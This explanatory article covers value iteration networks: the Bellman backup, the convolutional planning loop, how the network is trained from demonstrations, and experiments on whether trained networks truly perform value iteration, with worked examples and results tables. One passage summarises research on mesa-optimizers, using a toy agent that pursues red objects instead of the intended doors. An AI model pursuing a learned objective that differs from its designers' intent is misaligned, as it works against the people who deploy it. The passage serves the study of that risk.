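# Value iteration networks and whether freely trained recurrent networks learn the same computation

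## What are value iteration and learned propagation?

Value iteration is an algorithm for finding the best way to act in an environment with known rules. It gives each state a number, called its value, and repeatedly updates that value using the values of the states that can come next, until the values settle. An agent that always picks the action that scores best under the settled values acts optimally.

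*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) built this algorithm into a neural network. Training adjusts the rewards and moves that the network plans with, while the planning loop stays fixed. Other networks, with no planning algorithm in their design, have learned to solve mazes and box-pushing puzzles. Such a network may still pass information about goals, obstacles or plans from cell to cell over many repeated updates. We call this learned propagation. Researchers can compare these networks with the built-in planners, whose algorithm is known, to test whether learned propagation amounts to value iteration or to some other procedure that solves the same puzzles.

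### Markov decision processes and the Bellman backup

Value iteration works on a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a problem in which an agent makes one decision after another. It has five ingredients:

- the states $s$ the agent can be in (in a maze, one per cell);
- the actions $a$ open to it;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the immediate payoff of an action;
- transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
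- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward once for every step of delay.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In an ordinary maze, the state only needs to include the agent's position. If the maze has a door that opens only for an agent carrying a key, the state must also include whether the agent has the key.

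A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on, and the optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest that any policy achieves. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is more specific: it measures what the agent gets by taking action $a$ now and acting well afterwards. Tamar and colleagues write value iteration as two lines, repeated for $n = 0, 1, 2$ and so on:

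$$Q_n(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} V_n(s')\, P(s'|s,a)$$

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a Q_n(s,a)$$

The two lines together make up one Bellman backup. For each action, the backup adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probability. It then keeps the largest total. A sweep performs one backup for every state.

Replacing the maximum with an average over a fixed policy's choices would make the same loop compute how good that policy is. The textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming* notes that the maximum is the only difference between the two procedures. The chapter also states that, under standard conditions, the values are guaranteed to approach $V^*$ from any starting numbers. Exact convergence formally takes infinitely many sweeps, so in practice a program stops once a sweep changes no value by more than a small threshold.

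### A corridor, sweep by sweep

Suppose an agent is in a straight corridor with a goal at one end. It can step left or right, and every step succeeds. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while all other moves give 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and every state's value starts at 0.

In the first sweep, the cell next to the goal has a move that gives a reward of 1 with no further reward after it, so the cell's value becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The cell at distance 2 stays at 0 because all its neighbours were at 0 when the sweep began. In the second sweep, its neighbour nearer the goal has a value of 1, so its own value becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The cell at distance 3 stays at 0 until the third sweep, when its value becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

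| Distance from goal | Start | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cell at distance $d$ therefore stays at 0 until sweep $d$, when it jumps to $0.9^{d-1}$. It never changes again, because values fall with distance and stepping away from the goal is never better than stepping towards it. Until the goal's influence reaches a cell, left and right tie at zero, so a planner that stops too early can only guess which way to move from distant cells.

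The delay of one sweep per cell occurs when the program reads all the old values from one array and writes the new ones into another. The pseudocode in *Dynamic Programming* overwrites a single array instead, so the order of visits matters. Starting beside the goal and working outwards fills the whole corridor in one sweep, while starting from the far end still gains only one cell per sweep. *Decision Processes*, a section of an online AI textbook, calls the one-state-at-a-time version asynchronous value iteration and says that it converges faster. A convolutional network updates all cells at once, so its values spread as the table shows.

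### The same order as breadth-first search

Breadth-first search is a simpler way to explore a maze. It starts from the goal and visits every cell one step away, then every cell two steps away, and so on. *Wavefront propagation algorithms* (LaValle, 2020) describes the version that robot planners use. The goal forms wavefront 0, its neighbours form wavefront 1, and their unexplored neighbours form wavefront 2. The algorithm gives each cell in wavefront 1 a distance of 1 and each cell in wavefront 2 a distance of 2, and it never revises a distance after assigning it.

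Value iteration also reaches the cells of a maze in this order if all steps are weighted equally. Suppose that after $k$ sweeps the non-zero cells are exactly those within $k$ steps of the goal. In the next sweep, a cell still at zero changes only if it touches one of them, so it is at distance $k+1$. The cells that become non-zero in each sweep are therefore LaValle's next wavefront. Pseudocode from Tufts University similarly treats any grid cell with a value above 0 as already visited.

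If the reward is instead −1 per step with no discount, every cell's value drops to −1 in the first sweep, and cells stop changing in breadth-first order.

Breadth-first search handles each cell once, and LaValle gives its running time as proportional to the number of reachable cells. Value iteration recomputes every cell in every sweep, including those whose values have stopped changing. This extra work is useful when steps have unequal costs.

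Suppose a grid has two rows and three columns. The top row holds a starting cell, a muddy cell with a penalty of 0.5 for entering, and the goal; the bottom row is clear floor. The route through the mud takes two steps, and the clean route around it takes four. After the second sweep of value iteration, the starting cell's value is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, based on the muddy route. The fourth sweep takes the clean route into account and raises the value to 0.729. Breadth-first search would assign the starting cell a distance of two steps and never revise it. On mazes where every step has the same penalty, value iteration doesn't revise its first estimate either, so the order in which cells become active can't show whether a network is running value iteration or breadth-first search.

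### Convolution, recurrence and the ConvLSTM

Convolutions are a natural way to carry out backups on a grid, and the value iteration network is built on this correspondence. A small square of weights, the kernel, slides over the grid. At each cell, the network multiplies the kernel's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. It uses the same weights at every cell, which is called weight sharing. For example, a three-by-three kernel might have 0.9 in the slot for the eastern neighbour and 0 in the other eight. Its output at each cell is the discounted value of the cell to the east, which is the action value of stepping east, leaving rewards aside. Four such kernels produce four grids, or channels, one per direction. Adding the rewards and keeping the largest of the four numbers at each cell completes one sweep over open floor.

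Ishida's doctoral thesis, *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), writes out value iteration for a grid with local moves and points out that the sum resembles a convolution but isn't one. In true value iteration, the transition probabilities vary from cell to cell, because a step east works on open floor but fails against a wall. A convolution applies the same weights in both cases, so a network with shared weights has to account for walls some other way, such as with low rewards.

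A recurrent network feeds a layer's output back in as its next input, using the same weights each time. The iteration count $K$ is the number of passes. Each pass widens the receptive field, the region of the input that can influence a given cell. A kernel $F$ cells wide, with $F$ odd, carries information at most $(F-1)/2$ cells per pass, so after $K$ passes the receptive field is $K(F-1)+1$ cells across. With $F = 3$ and $K = 10$, it is 21 cells across, ten in each direction, because information moves at most one cell per pass, as in the corridor. Tamar and colleagues chose $K$ in proportion to the size of the grid so that information from the goal could reach every cell.

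Freely trained networks, whose architecture prescribes no planning algorithm, often use a more general recurrent layer. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with a memory that learned gates write to, erase and read out. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional LSTM Network*, laid this memory out on a grid in order to forecast rainfall from radar maps. The core of their ConvLSTM is

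$$N_t = \tanh(W_{hc} * H_{t-1} + W_{xc} * X_t + b_c)$$

$$C_t = i_t \circ N_t + f_t \circ C_{t-1}$$

$$H_t = o_t \circ \tanh(C_t)$$

where $*$ is convolution and $\circ$ multiplies two grids entry by entry. $X_t$ is the input, $N_t$ the new material on offer to the memory, $C_t$ the memory itself and $H_t$ the hidden state, which the layer passes on to its own next update. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old memory survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much new material enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. Further convolutions compute the gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. Information moves sideways in the convolutions over $H_{t-1}$, through which a cell's next memory depends on the last hidden states of its neighbours.

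Shi and colleagues showed how much this passing of information between neighbouring cells matters. Their networks took ten frames of two handwritten digits bouncing around a small window and predicted the next ten. A two-layer ConvLSTM with hidden-state kernels five cells wide had an error of about 3,734 (cross-entropy per sequence, where lower is better). A two-layer network of similar size had hidden-state kernels one cell wide, which can't pass anything between neighbours by that route. Its error was 4,783, even though its input kernel was wider. An ordinary LSTM with no grid structure scored 4,832.

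The ConvLSTM equations include no maximum over actions and no discount factor, and training may or may not produce weights that compute something equivalent. If a purely convolutional network reacts to a goal beyond the reach of a single update, it must have relayed information about the goal through the cells in between. That information could be a discounted value, as in value iteration, but it could also be a count of steps, a marker that means only "reachable", or a piece of a path.

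### Built-in, imitated and emergent algorithms

A network can come to implement an algorithm in three ways, and each requires different evidence to show that the algorithm is there.

The value iteration network has the structure of value iteration built in. Tamar and colleagues fixed the loop of convolution and maximum, and left the rewards and transitions to be learned. In their grid experiments, they trained the network to copy an expert's optimal actions, so the training data contained no intermediate values from any algorithm. They describe the module as capable of performing approximate value iteration. The architecture permits that computation but does not guarantee that the trained weights carry it out.

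In the imitated case the network has a general architecture and its training data spell out the algorithm's steps. A common target is Bellman-Ford, which finds the shortest paths from a source node through a network of weighted links. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) gives its update as

$$d_{\text{new}}(v) = \min\Big(d_{\text{old}}(v),\ \min_{u}\,\big[w(u,v) + d_{\text{old}}(u)\big]\Big)$$

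where $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are the estimates of a node's distance from the source before and after the update, $u$ runs over the neighbours of node $v$, and $w(u,v)$ is the length of a link. This is a close relative of the Bellman backup, with a minimum over summed lengths in place of a maximum over discounted rewards. A graph neural network, in which each node updates itself from its neighbours' messages, has much the same form. Training requires it to reproduce the distances and back-pointers after every round of the loop, and researchers call these intermediate targets hints. Work on imitation continues: *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) sets out Bellman-Ford as explicit instructions for graphs with non-negative link lengths and a cap on the number of links per node. Every variable there occupies a fixed number of bits $l$,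 which limits the graph to $2^l - 1$ nodes. With imitation of this kind, a researcher can check the network against the algorithm step by step, because the correct intermediate values exist in advance.

An emergent algorithm is one that a network learns from training on the task alone, without the architecture or the data prescribing it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) discuss TreeQN, an agent designed with an internal tree search, and suggest that an ordinary agent with a sufficiently expressive network could learn a similar search by itself. This was a conjecture about planning agents in 2019, although they could cite experiments in which recurrent networks had learned optimization algorithms. They also argue that whether a system searches internally depends on its structure and can't be determined from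 its behaviour alone. A network may solve every maze in a test set by search or by using many learned rules of thumb, and researchers would have to examine its activations and weights to find out which.

The emergent case matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned network that itself runs an optimization process, and warn that its objective may differ from its training reward. In their toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. If the doors later turn blue and other red objects appear, the agent may navigate competently to the red objects instead. They considered the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers very poorly understood, which gives some significance to the later claim that an agent trained on the box-pushing puzzle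 Sokoban is a mesa-optimizer.

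## How does a value iteration network work?

A value iteration network takes an image of a grid, with the obstacles and the goal marked, and outputs a move for an agent in one of the cells. To choose the move, it computes a reward for every cell and runs K Bellman backups on those rewards. Each step is differentiable, so Tamar and colleagues could train the whole network by gradient descent, like an image classifier.

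The network plans on a simplified internal problem rather than on the real task. Tamar and colleagues write the real task as $M$ and the internal problem as $\bar M$, and they mark every quantity in the internal problem with a bar. They assume only that a good plan for $\bar M$ contains useful information about what to do in $M$. On their grids, $\bar M$ has one state per cell. The real task would need far more states, because the obstacles differ between maps and each state would have to include their positions. One state per cell is enough for $\bar M$ because the network computes new rewards for each map.

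### The reward map

The input image has two channels. One holds a 1 in every cell with an obstacle and a 0 elsewhere, and the other holds a single 1 at the goal. A small convolutional network, $f_R$, turns them into the reward map $\bar R$, a grid with one number per cell. The network's first layer has 150 kernels, each three cells wide, and its second layer combines their outputs with one kernel of the same width.

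A useful reward map would have a high number at the goal and low numbers at obstacles. The designers don't supply those numbers, so the network has to learn them in training. With two layers of three-by-three kernels, each cell's reward depends only on the five-by-five patch of image around it, so the reward map can't contain a whole route. Information about a goal outside that patch can reach the cell only through the planning loop.

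### The planning loop

Each pass of the loop applies convolutions to the reward map and the current value map. The result is a stack of grids called Q channels, one for each internal action. Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, write the update in a form that keeps the reward weights and the value weights apart. With slightly different symbols, it is

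$$\bar Q^{(k)}_a(s) = \sum_{\delta}\Big(W^R_{a,\delta}\,\bar R(s+\delta) + W^V_{a,\delta}\,\bar V^{(k-1)}(s+\delta)\Big)$$

$$\bar V^{(k)}(s) = \max_a \bar Q^{(k)}_a(s)$$

Here $\delta$ runs over the three-by-three patch centred on the cell, and $W^R$ and $W^V$ are learned kernels. Tamar and colleagues stack the reward map and the value map as two input channels of one convolution, which gives the same sum. The first pass uses the rewards alone. Each later pass, up to the K-th, uses the same reward map and the value map from the previous pass.

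In image classifiers, a maximum usually keeps the largest number among neighbouring positions and shrinks the image. In this network the maximum runs across the Q channels at a single cell, so the value map keeps its full size. Each part of the Bellman backup has a counterpart:

| Bellman backup | Value iteration network | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| State $s$ | A cell of the grid | Fixed by design |
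| Action $a$ | One Q channel | Number fixed, meaning learned |
| Reward $R(s,a)$ | $\sum_\delta W^R_{a,\delta}\,\bar R(s+\delta)$ | Learned |
| Discounted transition probability $\gamma P(s' \mid s,a)$ | Kernel weight $W^V_{a,\delta}$ | Learned |
| Value of the next state $V_n(s')$ | $\bar V^{(k-1)}(s+\delta)$ | Computed in the previous pass |
| Maximum over actions | Maximum over Q channels | Fixed by design |
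| One sweep | One of K passes | Fixed by design |

The network has no separate discount factor. The kernel $W^V$ has to represent both the discount and the transition probabilities. If a kernel represented real transitions, its nine weights would be non-negative and sum to $\gamma$. Training can make weights negative or push their sum above 1, and the values may then keep growing from pass to pass instead of converging.

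Because the kernels are the same in every cell, *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) describes the loop as a special case of value iteration on a grid. Walls can affect the plan only through the reward map.

In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) describe the same loop as a recurrent network. The value map is the hidden state, the reward map is the input at every step, and the maximum over channels is an unusual activation function. They point out that this hidden state has essentially one number per cell. A ConvLSTM has many channels, so it could carry a distance, a direction and a piece of a path at the same time.

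### One update by hand

In one experiment, Tamar and colleagues initialized the planning kernels by hand before training. The kernel for moving north-west, for example, had $\gamma$ in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Such kernels make the update easy to follow on a small grid.

Suppose a three-by-three grid has the goal in the top right corner and an obstacle in the centre, and that the reward map is

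$$\bar R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The agent can move north, south, east or west. As in the earlier convolution example, the value kernel $W^V$ for each direction has 0.9 in the slot for the neighbour in that direction and 0 elsewhere. The reward kernel $W^R$ has 1 in the same slot and 0 elsewhere. The Q value of a step is therefore the reward of the cell it leads to plus 0.9 times that cell's value. Positions outside the grid count as 0.

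In the first pass there are no values yet, so each Q value is just the neighbour's reward. Only the two cells beside the goal have a step that earns 1:

$$\bar V^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second pass uses these values as well as the rewards, and produces four Q channels:

$$\bar Q_{\text{north}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \bar Q_{\text{south}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

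$$\bar Q_{\text{east}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \bar Q_{\text{west}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Taking the largest of the four numbers at each position gives the new value map:

$$\bar V^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

From the top left cell, a step east leads to a cell with a reward of 0 and a value of 1, so its Q value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The other three steps have Q values of 0, so the cell's new value is the maximum, 0.9. From the cell just below, a step east would enter the obstacle and has a Q value of −1. The maximum there is 0, so that cell's value is 0. In the third pass it rises to 0.81, because the cell above now has a value of 0.9.

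The goal's own value is 0.9 after the second pass because the internal problem doesn't end at the goal, so an agent could step out and back in to collect the reward again. The values of the cells beside the goal therefore rise from 1 to 1.81 in the third pass and approach about 5.26 with more passes. In the corridor example, where reaching the goal ended the episode, the cell beside the goal stayed at 1. The repeated reward changes the values, but in every cell other than the goal, a step along a shortest route still scores best.

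### From Q channels to a move

After the last pass, the network reads only the Q channels at the agent's own cell, a step Tamar and colleagues call attention. In the example, if the agent is in the top left cell, the network reads 0 for north, 0 for south, 0.9 for east and 0 for west after two passes. These numbers are enough to choose a move because they already combine the rewards and values of the neighbouring cells.

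A final layer multiplies the Q values by learned weights and applies a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. Suppose each channel affects only the score for its own direction. With weights of 1, east would get a probability of about 45%, and with weights of 5, about 97%. For an agent in the bottom left corner, all four Q values would still be zero after two passes, and it would need four passes to get any information about the goal. Tamar and colleagues used 10, 20 and 36 passes for grids 8, 16 and 28 cells wide.

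The grid networks in "Value Iteration Networks" had ten Q channels, although the agent could move in only eight directions. The design therefore doesn't pair each channel with one move. The final layer learns how much each channel counts towards each move, so a researcher has to look at the trained weights to find out what a channel stands for.

### Training without labelled values

The designers choose the size of the grid, the width of the kernels, the number of Q channels and the number of passes. They also fix the maximum over channels, the attention step and the rule that every cell and every pass share the same kernels. Training sets the weights of $f_R$, the planning kernels and the final layer. The planning kernels are a small part of the network, with only 180 weights. Each of the ten channels has nine weights for the reward map and nine for the value map.

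For the main experiments, Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 random grids and used an ordinary planning algorithm to find seven shortest paths on each. Every step of a path became a training example, consisting of the image, the agent's position and the direction the algorithm chose. They used the standard classification loss, which falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the algorithm's chosen direction.

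None of these examples includes a correct value or reward. Suppose the algorithm moved east and the network gave east a low probability. Gradient descent then changes the weights to raise the score for east at that cell. That score depends on the neighbours' values, which depend on whichever Q channel was largest at each neighbour in the previous pass, and so on back to the reward map. The gradient follows this chain through all K passes. If the moves those channels represent lead to the goal, the update can raise the reward there by adjusting the weights of $f_R$, which also gives goals on other maps higher rewards.

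The drawback is that correct moves don't determine the values. If every reward doubles, every value doubles, and halving the weights of the final layer then gives the same move probabilities. Ishida and Henriques describe the same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an expert's reward function from their behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same path.

Earlier maze networks did learn from labelled values. In *Beyond Feedforward Models Trained by Backpropagation*, Ilin, Kozma and Werbos (2007) put a copy of the same small network in every cell of a grid, connected each copy to its four neighbours and ran them for 20 internal steps. Each cell then output an estimate of its path length to the goal. Training reduced the difference between these estimates and the correct lengths, which a dynamic programming algorithm had computed in advance.

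The network was trained on 30 small mazes and tested on 10 new ones. After 150 training cycles, 75–80% of the directions implied by its estimates were correct on the new mazes. This accuracy required training with an extended Kalman filter, which also tracks uncertainty about the weights. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy stayed near chance (50%).

Networks of this type date from the 1990s, when *Neural Network Design for J Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* applied them to maze navigation. *The Cellular Simultaneous Recurrent Network Adaptive Critic Design* (Wunsch and Marks, 2000) then derived a simple solution to the maze problem that needs no training. The architecture could therefore represent a correct solution, but it was difficult to find one by training. Tamar and colleagues cite the work of Ilin, Kozma and Werbos as a precursor. The 2007 network of Ilin, Kozma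 and Werbos had to learn its update rule but was trained on the correct values, whereas the value iteration network has the convolution and maximum built in and is trained only on correct moves.

### Tests against reactive networks

Tamar and colleagues compared their network with two reactive networks, which map the image to a move without a planning loop. One was a convolutional neural network (CNN) with five convolutional layers and a fully connected output, inspired by a network that plays Atari games. The other was a fully convolutional network (FCN) whose first layer had kernels large enough to span the whole image, so that information about the goal could reach every cell at once.

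All three networks were trained on demonstrations and then tested on new maps with random obstacles, goals and starting positions. The error rate below is the share of moves that differed from the planning algorithm's. A run succeeded if the agent reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

| Grid | VIN error | VIN success | CNN error | CNN success | FCN error | FCN success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
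| 8×8 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 2% | 97.9% | 1% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 5% | 99.3% | 10% | 87.6% | 7% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 11% | 97% | 13% | 74.2% | 9% | 76.6% |

On the largest grids, the FCN matched the algorithm's moves more often than the VIN did, yet it failed on nearly a quarter of its runs while the VIN failed on 3%. Some mismatches are harmless because several paths can be equally short. For example, an agent on open floor can reach a goal three cells east and one cell north by taking two steps east and one diagonal step in any order, but the demonstration contains only one of the three orders. A mismatch beside an obstacle, however, may end the run. If every mismatch ended the run and mismatches occurred independently, an error rate of 11% would let only about one in ten 20-step runs succeed.

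Tamar and colleagues conclude that the VIN makes its errors on less important parts of the path, while the reactive networks learn the easily predicted moves but fail on the complete task. This fits the VIN's design. An agent that chooses every move from the same value map can take a different route from the demonstration and still reach the goal. However, the evidence is indirect, because neither the error rate nor the success rate shows where on the path the errors occurred.

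The success rates also apply only to maps with randomly scattered obstacles, which are easier to get around than the corridors and dead ends of a maze. The test maps were new, but their obstacles were scattered like those in the training maps.

Tamar and colleagues also tested the rule that all passes share the same kernels. They gave each of the K passes its own weights and trained this untied version on 16×16 grids. With 20 passes, the planning part has about 3,600 weights instead of 180.

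| Share of training data | Success with shared weights | Success with untied weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

The untied network could in principle learn the same kernels for every pass and do as well as the original. Training didn't produce such a solution, and the performance gap was widest when data were scarce. With all the data, the two versions had the same error rate of 5%, but their success rates differed by almost four percentage points.

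The untied network also did better than the CNN, which reached 87.6% on grids of this size. Weight sharing therefore explains only part of the VIN's advantage. The rest could come from the maximum over channels, the greater depth, the attention step or the absence of the CNN's pooling layers, which reduce the resolution of the map, but the experiment doesn't separate these factors.

### Reinforcement learning and other tasks

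Tamar and colleagues also trained the network by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. The agent moved in four directions and received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. The learning algorithm used these rewards to adjust the network's weights, but the network still had to compute its own reward map from the image.

An untrained agent moves at random and almost never reaches a distant goal, so it would have learned little from difficult maps. Training therefore began with goals one step away and increased the distance each time the agent's average return was high enough. On new 8×8 maps, the VIN succeeded in 90.9% of runs and a CNN in 86.9%. On 16×16 maps, the VIN succeeded in 82.5% and the CNN in 33.1%, even though the CNN had twice as many training iterations. The VIN's advantage thus doesn't depend on copying an expert, although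 with demonstrations it succeeded in 99.3% of runs on the larger maps.

Three other tasks tested whether the planning loop could work without a ready-made map of obstacles or a matching grid:

- **Mars terrain.** The network received a grayscale overhead photograph and had to avoid slopes of 10 degrees or more, without access to elevation data. It succeeded in 84.8% of runs. A planner that used a separate obstacle classifier, trained on labelled slopes, reached 90.3%. The VIN had to learn which parts of a photograph to avoid from the demonstrated moves alone.
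- **Continuous control.** The network applied forces to a particle with mass and inertia, and planned on a coarse 16×16 grid laid over the scene. On test maps the particle ended at an average distance of 0.35 from the target, compared with 0.59 for a CNN.
- **Web navigation.** The network followed links on a simplified version of Wikipedia towards a page that matched a query, while planning on a graph with less than 3% of the site's pages. From the home page it solved 1,030 of 2,000 queries, and a reactive network solved 1,025. From random pages the two solved 346 and 304 of 4,000.

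The Mars result shows that the reward map can be learned from raw images. The web experiment is the only one in which the planner didn't work on a grid, and its gains were small.

### The learned reward and value maps

To see what the network had learned, Tamar and colleagues plotted its reward map and final value map for one sample grid. The rewards were very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The values were highest at the goal and rose towards it along routes around the obstacles. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a useful planning computation.

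The plot shows that the network's internal maps for this grid resemble rewards and values, even though the training examples contained only moves and the network could have solved the task with very different maps. The small penalty on open floor makes sense because it favours shorter paths.

The plot isn't enough to identify the exact computation, because many value maps lead to the same moves. If $d$ is the distance to the goal, a map of $0.9^{d-1}$ and a map of $-d$ both rise towards the goal and send the agent along the same paths, but only $0.9^{d-1}$ involves a discount. The plot also shows the values only after the last pass, so it doesn't show the order in which the cells changed or whether the values had settled.

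In the worked example, the highest values are beside the goal because a step earns the reward of the cell it enters. In the plot, the peak is on the goal, as it would be if a step earned the reward of the cell it leaves. The trained kernels may work this way, but confirming it would require inspecting the weights.

Later plots of trained VINs partly agree with those in the original paper. Lee and colleagues trained a VIN on mazes and found large negative rewards at the walls and a large positive reward at the goal. Ishida and Henriques first reproduced the original paper's near-perfect results on the same kind of map. They then trained a VIN on 15×15 mazes, where it reached the goal in 75.6% of attempts on average, but this rate varied widely across their three training runs, with a standard deviation of 20.6 percentage points. In a value map they plotted for one of these mazes, a cell away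 from the goal had a higher value than the cells around it, and the agent got stuck there.

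## Does a trained value iteration network really perform value iteration?

A trained VIN runs the value iteration loop, but on an internal problem whose rules differ from those of the maze. Because its planning kernels are the same in every cell, a step east works everywhere in the internal problem, even into a wall. Tamar and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote and observed that the network still planned successful routes by shaping the rewards. Lee and colleagues made the stronger claim that a VIN cannot solve a maze the way value iteration on the true maze does. Whether its values are still correct depends on the rewards it has learned.

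### Walls as expensive floor

The workaround is to treat a wall as a floor cell with a penalty for entering it. In principle, if the penalty is large enough that no best route enters a wall, every floor cell has exactly the same value as in the real maze. Only the wall cells have fictitious values, and the agent never stands on them.

How large the wall penalty must be depends on the maze. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, there is no discount, and the goal lies just behind a wall. The route through the wall takes 2 steps and the detour takes 12. With a wall penalty of 6, the total penalty is 2 + 6 = 8 through the wall and 12 for the detour, so the planner chooses the route through the wall. The two routes tie at a wall penalty of 10, and the planner takes the detour only if the penalty is higher. An agent that follows a plan through the wall either crashes or stays where it is. If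 it stays, the map hasn't changed, so the network produces the same plan again and the agent is stuck.

On a larger map the detour might take 60 steps, and the penalty would have to exceed 58. A penalty large enough for every detour on small maps can therefore be too low on larger ones. *Value Propagation Networks* identifies this as a main obstacle to using such planners on maps larger than those in training.

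Discounting limits the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step penalties on even an endless detour add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while those for the two steps through the wall add up to 1.9. Going through the wall never saves more than 8.1, so any wall penalty above 8.1 would work on a map of any size. But a VIN need not learn such a penalty. Its kernels may not contain a discount below 1, and if all the training maps have short detours, a smaller penalty is enough to produce the demonstrated moves.

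The penalty also doesn't stop values from passing through walls. In the earlier three-by-three example, the obstacle in the centre had a reward of −1, but its value rose to 0.9 in the second pass because the goal was nearby. In the third pass, a step into the obstacle from the west therefore scores −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19, a much weaker deterrent than −1.

Ishida and Henriques list three further differences from ideal value iteration on a grid:

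- The VIN takes its maximum over all actions, including illegal ones such as moving into an obstacle.
- Its reward map attaches penalties to cells and can't penalize a particular move between two cells. If the rules forbid squeezing diagonally between two wall cells, for example, both ends of the forbidden move are ordinary floor, and a penalty on either would also discourage legal moves.
- It has separate kernels for rewards and values, so neither kernel has to match the probabilities of real moves.

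A Bellman backup allows any reward that depends on the state and action, so the loop with separate reward and value kernels is still value iteration for some decision process, provided that the value kernels behave like discounted transition probabilities. However, that process may have little to do with the maze.

### What trained networks do at walls

Ishida and Henriques tested how well the workaround works in a trained network. They trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and checked, for every state, whether the network scored all the legal moves above all the moves that would cause a collision. The network failed this test in 24.6% of states.

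A state fails this test if at least one collision scores higher than at least one legal move, even if the highest-scoring move is legal. The agent takes only the highest-scoring move, so 24.6% is an upper limit on the share of states where it would choose to hit a wall. Ishida and Henriques call this an unacceptably high chance of collisions, but the actual chance may be lower. The result does show that the learned penalties often fail to rule out illegal moves.

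The false peak in their VIN's value map, where the agent got stuck, is a different kind of evidence. Under the true, settled values, every cell more than one step from the goal has a higher-valued neighbour, the next cell on a shortest route. A correct value map therefore can't have a peak at any of these cells, however the network scales its values. Too few passes, poor rewards or poor kernels could have caused the false peak. In a later account of the experiments, Ishida reports choosing the number of passes from a range of 20 to 100, which makes too few passes a less likely explanation on a 15×15 maze.

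A limited search found no study that measures how closely a trained VIN's value map matches the true values on a set of test mazes. The ranking test comes closest, but it concerns legal and illegal moves, and a network could pass it even if all its values were wrong. The plot by Tamar and colleagues covers a single grid, and they judged it by eye.

### A separate kernel for every cell

Lee and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch by letting the kernels vary across the maze. In their Hyper-VIN, an extra network takes the maze as input and outputs a set of planning kernels for each cell. The update is otherwise the same as in a VIN. At a cell with a wall to the east, the kernel for moving east can put its weight on the centre slot, which represents staying in place. With the right kernels in every cell, the loop is exact value iteration on the true maze and needs no wall penalties.

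This made the Hyper-VIN a test of what such networks learn. Lee and colleagues reasoned that if it had performed as well as the algorithm it contains, that would have been some evidence that these planners compute values rather than act as ordinary recurrent networks with a less interpretable internal code.

They trained each network seven times on the same set of 15×15 mazes, with 20 passes and kernels three cells wide. The Hyper-VIN needed so much memory that they halved the width of all the networks. For comparison, they ran exact value iteration, which uses the true rules of the maze. In one set of tests the agent could move in four directions, and in the other, with turning, it could only move forward or rotate by 90 degrees. The table gives the share of starting states from which the agent took a shortest path, and the share from which it reached the goal at all, with standard deviations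 across runs.

| Movement and measure | Exact value iteration | VIN | Hyper-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four directions: shortest path | 94.2% | 85.8% ± 6.6 | 75.1% ± 11.4 |
| Four directions: reached goal | 94.2% | 87.1% ± 5.7 | 80.2% ± 9.5 |
| Turning: shortest path | 85.1% | 97.8% ± 0.1 | 77.6% ± 1.9 |
| Turning: reached goal | 85.1% | 98.7% ± 0.1 | 94.8% ± 0.6 |

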